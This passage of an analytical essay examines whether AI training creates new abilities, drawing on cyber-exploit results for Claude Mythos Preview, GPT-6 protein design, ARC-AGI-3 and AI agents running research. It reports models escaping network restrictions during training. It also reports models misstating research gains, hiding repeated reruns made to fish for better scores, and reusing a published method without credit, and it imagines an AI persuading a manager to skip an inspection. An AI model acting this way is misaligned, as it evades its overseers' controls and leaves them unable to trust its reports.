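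After mathematics practice, Qwen solved more AIME 2024 problems on a single try, but the share it solved within 1,024 tries fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a loss of only two of the 30 problems. On BoxNet, a task the untrained model could rarely do, the share rose from 34% to 51%.

The two explanations can also overlap when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the proof on about 0.6% of its attempts (0.6¹⁰), so 64 attempts would probably all fail. If practice makes each step 95% reliable, it completes the proof about 60% of the time. Practice only improved steps the model could already do, but the result is, in practice, a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way, by improving simple skills until the model can combine them.

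The most useful experiments control a model's pretraining data, so that researchers know what it has already seen. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic stories that needed two to ten operations. Further practice on these stories made the models more likely to succeed on the first try, but didn't increase the number of problems they could solve in 128 tries. Practice on stories with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models could do reliably, did increase that number. The models even improved on stories with 15 to 20 operations, which they had hardly ever solved before.

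The same researchers found that reinforcement learning could carry a skill into a new setting only if the models had seen enough of that setting in pretraining. During pretraining, the models saw arithmetic of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, and only the simplest arithmetic in another. Reinforcement learning then covered both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the models failed to carry the skill over. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even the longest problems in the new setting.

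Two other experiments are consistent with this. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human chess games and then with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, the models became more likely to choose good moves they already favoured. On hard ones, they began to choose correct moves they had almost never made before, though they also became more likely to choose some wrong moves. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when models with 8 billion parameters lacked basic skills after pretraining, teaching them those skills took about as much further training as pretraining itself.

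*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved but suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the model can already do, which seems right. Most of the broad gains in mathematics are better explained by training drawing out abilities the model already had, since many kinds of practice produce these gains and sometimes a single word can too. For tasks just beyond a model's reach, the controlled experiments are good evidence that practice can add something. They are much weaker evidence for far transfer, because the models practised harder versions of the same task or the same arithmetic in a different story.

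### Do these results apply to the largest models?

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many had far fewer. Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, but those models are probably many times larger, and the companies train them for much longer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model for about three days on 160 chips, a tiny training run by the standards of a leading laboratory.

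Larger models may gain more broadly from training in one field. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and did better after it. They found the same for a language model trained on mathematical text. Leading models are pretrained on far more text about nearly every subject, so reinforcement learning has more knowledge to draw out. Longer training may also bring further gains. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 extra steps raised a model's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after it had seemed to stop improving.

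Some of the gains in small models may not occur in large ones. A finished commercial model already answers in the right form and works through hard problems before answering, so practice in one field can't improve its scores elsewhere by teaching it these habits. Gemma, which had already had some of this training, gained much less than Qwen on several tests and got worse on others.

The pattern across fields was very similar in the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained. That is mildly reassuring, though the larger model is less than five times the size of the smaller one. But the two models differed on AIME problems. The trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over the original once each had 64 tries, while the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original throughout.

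Even the 1% threshold from the arithmetic stories is hard to apply to leading models, because we don't know whether the share of text on a subject matters or the amount. In that experiment, 1% of pretraining was about 100 million word fragments. A leading model might see far more text than that about psychology, even if psychology made up much less than 1% of the total.

The choice of fields also limits what these experiments can show. Nearly all of them used practice problems whose answers a program could check, so they provide little evidence about persuading or understanding people. The closest thing to a psychology test was HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish exams for healthcare specialists that covers psychology, medicine, nursing and other subjects. After mathematics practice, Qwen's score rose by 2.6 points in Huan and colleagues' experiment and by 0.9 points in the newer one,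 while Gemma's fell by half a point.

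## Have leading models gained abilities their developers did not aim for?

Researchers can train two copies of a small model differently and compare them. Only the developers can do this with the largest models, and they rarely publish the results, so outsiders mostly rely on what a company says after an ability has appeared. In two especially relevant cases from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at breaking into software, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models designed new proteins.

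### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose language model, but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers because it considered the model so capable in computer security. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program misbehave. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

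In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated a test in which models had to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times. In a second test, the researchers ran each model on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst failure it caused on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs.

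Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. In their account, the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and the improvements that made the model better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. If so, fixing and exploiting software flaws are partly the same skill, since both require a programmer to understand exactly why the code goes wrong.

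A general improvement could explain even a jump from 2 successes to 181, because an exploit takes many steps and a single mistake can ruin it. If each model had 300 attempts, their success rates would be about 0.7% and 60%. That is nearly the same change as in the earlier ten-step proof example, where each step only had to become more reliable.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test that shows this effect. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. Getting just 38% further on average was enough to turn an attack that always failed into one that sometimes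 worked. The institute adds that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly measure skill at writing exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about three months ahead.

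The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use, so they may have found more simply because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more than the AI tools the project already used.

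### Did Anthropic train the skill after all?

Beren Millidge suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on security tasks, though he calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information. One of his reasons is that security suits reinforcement learning almost perfectly, because models can practise on a vast amount of free software and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic also had coding environments and had been testing its models' attack skills for safety reasons, so it would have had little left to build.

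Millidge's other reason is the pattern of scores. Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering, and less at most other things. He expects a larger pretrained model to bring broad, modest gains, and thinks a much larger gain in one field usually comes from work on that field.

The first reason shows only that Anthropic could easily have done this. Success depends on getting many steps right, which weakens the second reason. A general gain in reliability will therefore look like a spike on any test that scores only finished attacks, but will look modest on a test of short questions.

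Anthropic and Millidge could both be partly right. "Did not explicitly train" might mean only that Anthropic trained the model on security no more than usual. Companies sometimes point out that a model with impressive results in mathematics is a general one, without implying that it never practised mathematics. Anthropic's ordinary training may likewise have included some security tasks for years. The jump would then have come from applying the usual training to a better model, and Anthropic could truthfully say that it hadn't aimed for the jump.

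Mythos Preview may have practised breaking into systems during training without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported that in about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got round restrictions on its network access and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. One outside estimate, based on public data, is that there were 100 million or more episodes. If so, the model did this at least 10,000 times, and the training probably rewarded it in many of those cases. A developer who looked only at the list of intended tasks would miss this practice.

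The model may not have learned much from this. It may have repeated the same few tricks, which would make it more likely to try to break restrictions but not much better at breaking unfamiliar ones. Some programmers also think the skill needs no special explanation, because attacking software takes nearly the same knowledge as writing it, and most software is poorly defended.

Epoch AI distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview. An early one, from partway through the model's development, was about as good at security as GPT-5.5, and the one Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. The AI Security Institute at first found that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial network, but according to Epoch AI, the April version completed it in three of ten attempts. The early version had almost certainly finished pretraining, so part of the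 improvement probably came from later training. This fits Millidge's view that reinforcement learning mattered a great deal, though it does not show which tasks that training used.

The second example is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later in 2026. Anthropic said it had intentionally avoided training this model on security tasks, a much stronger statement than the one about Mythos Preview. Opus 5 still improved substantially at security as it became more capable in general. It came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws, but remained well behind at exploiting them. The two models may differ in size and in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of security training. It is still the best public evidence on the question, and it suggests that finding flaws depends mostly on general programming skill, while exploiting them depends more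 on practice.

### Proteins from a language model

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Many drugs are proteins that work by sticking to another protein in the body. Biologists call a protein a binder if it is designed to stick to a chosen target. Researchers usually design binders with specialised AI systems such as RFdiffusion, which was trained on known protein structures.

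On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), describes the laboratory tests, which the protein company Onava carried out. GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small binders to fit five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences for those shapes and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

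All five targets had at least one success, but the numbers varied widely. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 for one target, 8, 5 and 3 for the next three, and 1 for the last.

Specialised systems have done better. RFdiffusion's developers reported a 19% success rate in 2023 after testing 95 designs for each of five targets. *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) reports much higher rates for newer protein models from Biohub, a research organisation. In August 2026, Anthropic reported good results with Claude, but Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) explains that Claude got them by directing specialised models. Claude's instructions contained about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of expert advice on which tools to use and which of their scores to trust.

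| System | Targets | Share of tested designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, with specialised models supplying sequences and choosing candidates | 5 | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion (2023) | 5 | 19% |
| Claude directing specialised models | 15 | About 22–35% |
| Biohub's protein models, small binders | 5 | 36–88% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable. Some targets are harder than others, and OpenAI points out that the rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers screen the designs beforehand and what they count as binding. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that general models have overtaken specialised ones at making new binders.

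In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 did more of the work itself, rewriting parts of proteins that already bound to a target. Of the 182 new sequences it produced for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound. This task is easier because the model could use the original protein as a rough guide. But it wasn't just copying, since for one target, half of the amino acids in a typical redesign differed from the original.

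OpenAI's models also did well in several computer-based tests. An unreleased model succeeded 43.7% of the time at building a protein around a fixed piece of structure, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on this task, but it fitted small molecules to proteins correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 50% for a specialised program. oaoage notes that memory may have affected some of these benchmarks, and that the models are still weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence.

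When OpenAI calls these capabilities "intrinsic," it means that the models made their designs without calling on specialised biology models. The term describes how the models work, so they could still have been trained on any amount of biology.

### How much biology was in the training?

Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested 22 finished language models for signs of protein data in their training. He gave them the beginnings of 668 proteins that almost nobody has written about, from bacteria and similar microbes, and asked for the next amino acid. He then shuffled each protein and asked again. A model trained on large numbers of sequences would do better on the real proteins, while one trained only on papers and textbooks about proteins would do equally badly on both versions.

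Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. It also did well on proteins first published after its training ended, so it had learned general patterns and was not just recalling memorized answers. The ability first appeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and grew sharply in later models. If Anthropic had said nothing and nobody had run this test, people might have mistaken Claude's improvement at protein tasks for a side effect of better reasoning.

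None of the OpenAI models Tu tested, including GPT-6 Astra and two versions of GPT-6.2, scored more than three percentage points higher on real proteins than on shuffled ones. OpenAI therefore probably didn't train them on protein sequences in bulk. That makes GPT-6 a better candidate than Claude for an ability that grew out of general skill.

But the models could have learned protein design in other ways. The targets in OpenAI's laboratory tests, such as VEGF-A and PD-L1, are important in medicine, and scientists have published a great deal about what binds to them. A model could also practise protein tasks in reinforcement learning without seeing many sequences, and Tu's test would not detect this.

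OpenAI had the means to target biology. It had already trained a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences and information about their evolution and function. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a series it describes as purpose-built for life sciences research. It could easily have used some of the same data or practice tasks for its general models.

GPT-Rosalind also shows that specialising can bring little benefit. OpenAI reported that it scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of data analysis in biology, while the company's general model GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%. The small difference suggests that general training had already supplied most of what the test requires. However, much of BixBench consists of writing code to analyse data, which general models are trained on heavily, so the gap could be much larger for laboratory work.

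Two studies of a related task, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, suggest caution about how much the models are reasoning. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known proteins, but much less accurately when they couldn't. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and argues that such models rely mainly on what they remember. This isn't very surprising, since Tu found protein sequences in the training of other recent Claude models. It also leaves the question open for GPT-6, which shows no sign of having memorised sequences and is better at design than at predicting structures.

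A model that OpenAI sells for office work and programming can now do part of a protein designer's job. This is some evidence that abilities arrive together, because the mathematics, physics and coding involved are useful in many other fields. The evidence would be much stronger if we knew that nobody at OpenAI had been working on protein design.

### Why do laboratories buy practice field by field?

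AI companies' spending may be better evidence than their statements about their models. They buy large numbers of training environments, often from specialist suppliers. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in December 2025 that this spending is a bad sign for anyone who expects general intelligence soon. Suppliers build environments to teach AI models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use before they start a job. Patel argued that all this preparation would be pointless if models were about to become able to learn at work as people do, and that if they weren't, human-level AI was not close.

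Patel illustrated the point with a biologist who spends part of her time looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. He thought the researcher had missed that people are useful because nobody has to set up a training process for each small part of their work.

Some people who follow AI closely hold a related view, that the two main kinds of training have opposite strengths. Pretraining gives a model some ability in almost everything, but little depth. Reinforcement learning can make it excellent, but mostly in fields for which developers have built practice tasks. On this view, surprises should be rare and fairly shallow, because someone has to choose each field in which a model becomes excellent.

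One reply is that a company may buy training environments for a field even when its model has already gained most of the relevant skill from training in other fields. Suppose a model trained mainly on programming gets 80% of accounting jobs right, but customers will pay only for one that gets 95% right. If reaching 95% would bring in $200 million a year, it makes sense to spend $10 million on accounting environments. We can infer from the purchase that the last 15 points were worth buying, but not where the first 80 came from. Similarly, hospitals spend heavily on training young doctors, but that doesn't mean the doctors lack general intelligence.

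Companies may also pay for training in many fields partly because they hope the gains will carry over to others. GPT-3 could do tasks nobody had trained it for because it had learned from such varied text, and training in hundreds of varied environments might have a similar effect. The experiments on small models give this some support, although many of the gains probably came from better working habits, which leading models already have.

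These replies show that heavy spending is compatible with a lot of transfer, but they don't fully answer Patel, whose argument is also about how much practice a model needs. A new accountant might learn a company's software in a week with help from a colleague, while a model might need thousands of practice tasks written by experts. The spending is therefore good evidence that current models learn new work less efficiently than people do, but weaker evidence that skills in different fields are separate.

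It would help to know how the amount of practice a model needs for each new field is changing. Suppose a company needed 10,000 practice tasks to make a model good at law, and two years later needed only 500 to make its successor equally good at insurance. Total spending could still rise, because it would become worthwhile to train models in more fields. But the drop in tasks would suggest that each ability was making the next one easier to learn, unless insurance is simply an easier subject. The companies have these figures, but outsiders see at most the total spending.

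### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

In the autumn of 2026 people argued about a much broader claim, that a model had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can learn and reason roughly as broadly as people can. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (8 October) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the claim when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. He suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model."

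OpenAI reported that Astra had set records in many fields at once, including mathematics and science. It also reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into exploits. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of risk for computer security in its safety framework.

Independent researchers and the creators of some benchmarks objected that Astra's records depended on heavy prompt optimisation, the careful adjustment of a model's instructions for a test. They also complained that OpenAI had not been open about its testing methods.

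This objection may matter less for safety than for other purposes. Good instructions can greatly raise a model's score. For example, making Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with "Okay" nearly doubled its mathematics score. But instructions can't do much for a model that lacks the underlying skill, so a score obtained this way can still show a real ability. It may even be the right score for assessing safety, because a determined attacker would also search for instructions that work.

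It is a poor measure of generality, though. If engineers spend weeks finding the best way to present a test to the model, they have done part of the adapting that a general intelligence is supposed to do for itself. Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns new tasks, so we would want to see how Astra handles an unfamiliar task without such help.

Even if Brockman is right about how broad Astra's abilities are, we can't tell from its records whether those abilities emerged together without being developed separately, because separate work on mathematics, science and security could produce the same records, as in the example of the four laboratories.

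### What would a developer have to disclose?

A statement such as "we did not train for this" is hard to interpret because training tasks don't fall into clear categories. An exercise in fixing a memory error is practice at programming and, to some extent, at security. Developers could be more informative by reporting roughly how many tasks of each kind they trained a model on, and how this compares with the previous model. The table lists this and some other records that would help.

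| Record | What it would settle for Mythos Preview | What it would settle for GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of practice tasks in the field and in closely related fields, compared with the previous model | Whether Anthropic increased its training on exploits | Whether OpenAI reused tasks or data from its specialised biology models |
| Scores at several points during training | Whether the jump came during a particular stage of reinforcement learning | Whether the models could already design proteins after pretraining |
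| Scores of a copy trained without those tasks | How far general skill at programming goes on its own | How far general skill at mathematics and code goes on its own |
| Practice that nobody intended | How often the training rewarded the model for escaping restrictions | Whether the models found published designs during other tasks |
| Forecasts that staff wrote down before training | Whether Anthropic expected the jump | Whether OpenAI expected the skill |

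The most informative test would be to compare the model with a copy trained without the relevant tasks. Training a second leading model from the beginning would be far too expensive, but a developer could save the model just before it starts training on those tasks, then train a copy for a while without them. Anthropic's explanation would be hard to dispute if the copy improved at security almost as much as the original did, and Millidge's would be hard to dispute if the copy barely improved.

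Forecasts would show what developers expected, which can differ from what they aimed for. Developers may foresee an ability they did not target, or be surprised by how fast a targeted one arrives. Surprises in either targeted or untargeted abilities can leave safety precautions out of date, so it is useful to know how often developers are wrong even about the skills they are working on.

Companies have reasons to keep these records private. Details of which practice tasks work would help competitors, and in computer security they could also help people who want to build a dangerous model. Instead of publishing the records, companies could show them to an outside body that already tests their models, such as the AI Security Institute, which could then report whether the company had aimed for the ability.

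## Can a system acquire a missing ability by its own efforts?

An AI that lacks an ability may be able to acquire it without waiting for its developers to add it. For example, an engineering AI that is good enough at programming or research could collect psychology data, write practice tasks and train a model on them itself. It could therefore gain an ability in psychology quickly, even if engineering and psychology have almost nothing in common.

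The Arbital page allows that an AI could acquire a missing ability by its own efforts. A human brain can't evolve a new region within a lifetime, but an AI that is very good at programming might build itself the equivalent fairly easily. Its other abilities could then rise to superhuman levels even if the fields shared no deep subproblems. Hanson's picture of a mind as thousands of separate tools is also compatible with this, as long as one of the tools is good at making others.

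The easiest way for a model to gain an ability is to learn a task while doing it. It can read a manual, try things out and keep notes without any change to the numbers in its network, but what it learns lasts only as long as the notes do.

An AI can also gain an ability by writing a tool. Suppose the engineering AI plays chess badly. Strong chess methods are well known, so it could write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen and play that program's moves. The model would still be bad at chess, but the model and the program together would be superhuman, and ability means what the whole system can do. GPT-6's use of code to design proteins was partly like this. But an AI can only write a tool if it can spell out a method that works, and nobody knows how to write a set of rules that recognises grief in a colleague's emails.

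An AI that lacks an ability could train a model to supply it, as human developers do. It would need examples or practice tasks, a way to score attempts, and enough computing power. The result might be a specialist model that the AI uses, or a new version of the AI itself.

### How long would it take?

A simple formula shows why people with very different views of intelligence can expect the same speed. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these quantities precisely:

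time to the new ability = (1 − s) × W / v

W is the number of days a human team would need to build the ability from nothing. s is the share of that work that the system's existing skills cover. v is the speed of whoever does the rest, as a multiple of the human team's speed.

Suppose W, the work needed to solve psychology at human speed, is 1,000 days. Someone who believes in general intelligence might think an excellent engineer has already solved 90% of psychology, which leaves 100 days of work at human speed. Someone who believes skills are separate might also estimate 100 days, because they think the engineer has solved none of it but the AI works ten times as fast as people.

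In the second case, the AI does 1,000 days' worth of work, so it leaves behind about ten times as many datasets, failed training runs and computing bills as in the first. A developer who keeps good records would be much more likely to notice, but would have only 100 days to do so.

The two cases also differ when some of the time is spent waiting. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 days go to seeing how people respond to advice. A faster worker can't shorten that wait, but a system that already understands most of psychology needs fewer trials.

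| Share already solved (s) | Speed (v) | Days, if all of it is work | Days, if 200 of the 1,000 are waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 280 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 28 |

Whether one believes in general intelligence matters most in fields where tests take a long time, such as medicine. In a field like programming, where a test takes seconds, a fast system with no head start can do as well as a slow one that has already solved most of the problem.

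### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills, and he devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all of the games. AI systems did very badly at first, but their scores rose quickly during 2026.

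| System | What it could keep from move to move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Recent actions, without its private reasoning | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Its reasoning, with older material condensed | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Its reasoning, with older material condensed | 99.9% |

The two models were scored on different sets of games, so the table is better for comparing set-ups than for comparing models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by Sol's low score because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too.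 Sol was like a player who has to work out the controls again after each move. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, its score nearly tripled and it produced a sixth as much text.

Nobody trained Sol further between the two tests. Changing two settings was enough to change the result, so a developer who had taken 13.3% as a measure of how well the model could learn would have been badly wrong.

Astra also needed less experience than people did, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game, a small example of a system making a tool for itself while it learns. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a note in this shorthand, which begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and records the level, the direction a hub is facing and the lengths of some moving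 parts.

Scores have kept rising. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% when it could keep its reasoning, and that the winner of a public competition for offline systems scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another competition entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card and a model that anyone can download. Its agents tested their guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, recorded which rules they had confirmed or ruled out, and saved useful scripts. None of the training used the test games.

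Frieder concludes that the score came from many separate improvements rather than a single component, as Hanson would have expected. But most of those improvements would help with any unfamiliar game, so a system with a complicated design can still learn broadly.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, found Astra impressive, particularly its use of symbolic models, which he has advocated for years. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games are small, their rules never change partway through, and every action gets an immediate response. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games, so some of its skill would have come from practice. Chollet's definition also accounts for a system's prior knowledge, which for Astra includes an enormous amount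 of text. The result is good evidence that AI can learn small, predictable worlds very efficiently, but much weaker evidence that it could learn to handle a resentful supplier in the same way.

### Can AI train a model to do something new?

Reports of one model training another began to appear in 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks.

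The PostTrainBench benchmark tests the same skill. An agent gets a small language model and a fixed amount of time, and is scored on how much it improves the model's answers to a set of questions. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that Locus, a system from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7%, more than any of the leading agents it was compared with. Locus also beat the human baseline, but only with a huge amount of computing power.

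The most detailed experiment of this kind involved removing faults, which is similar to adding an ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten common failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, checked how much the scores had improved, and then tried again. The agents could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one, so the experiment is a better guide to how an AI might gain an ability when it has no stronger model to imitate.

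The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark instead of several, the improvements didn't generalise. An AI that tried to learn psychology from a single exam might likewise learn very little beyond how to pass it.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten failures from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it and try again. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it a little. The scoring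 was strict, since a method got zero for a failure unless it improved every benchmark for that failure.

Still, being able to make 150 attempts is an advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. When a score can automatically separate good ideas from bad ones, it may not matter much that each idea is no better than a person's. In the formula, v can be high even if the AI is no cleverer than the people it replaces.

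### What happens when there is no recipe?

AI has done much worse at inventing new training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. Human researchers had recently published a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and the two models had to find a new method that was as good. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper on the published method.

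GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but it ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

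Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, without saying so, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several failed experiments. So a lack of ideas can't be the only problem, because the models also had trouble making a good idea work.

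In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the main questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

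The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like those the human authors had chosen. But they tested these ideas on small, handpicked or artificial datasets, decided they didn't work, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget unused. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

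These were only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. Still, both studies found that models are good at raising a score they are told to raise, but bad at deciding what to try and judging whether it has worked.

This may matter less for gaining a missing ability than it seems. Developers usually improve a model at law or accounting by applying a known training method to new data and practice tasks, and most of that work is engineering that agents already do well. The engineering AI might not need to invent a significant new method to learn psychology. But it would need to judge its own progress honestly, and both Sol and Fable 5 did that badly even when they had a clear score to go by.

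### Which subjects can an AI teach itself?

People in some professions have a similar problem. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on how people become experts, and finds that practice helps only with good feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among those whose experience leads to good performance, and clinical psychologists, counsellors and personnel selectors among those whose experience doesn't.

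A weather forecaster does much the same task every day and learns the next morning whether she was right, but a counsellor sees a different person each time and may never find out whether the advice helped. An AI that worked ten times as fast as a counsellor would have the same difficulty, because it could still repeat its mistakes without discovering them.

Some parts of psychology are easier to learn than others, though. An AI trying to persuade people would find out within minutes whether someone had agreed, and a widely used chatbot could have millions of conversations to learn from. Finding out whether a person's life had improved could take years. An AI that learned psychology from experience alone might therefore become good at persuading the tired manager to skip an inspection long before it became good at helping him.

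An AI might also be able to create feedback where a field has little. Long-term political forecasters get little feedback, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts made such forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers. But in a later contest, people forecast nearer events that the organisers could score, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best forecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. An AI could similarly make and score thousands of short-term predictions about people, although it would still have to wait for the outcomes.

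### How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Between August and October 2026, the research organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which gave it internal data and let it interview about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

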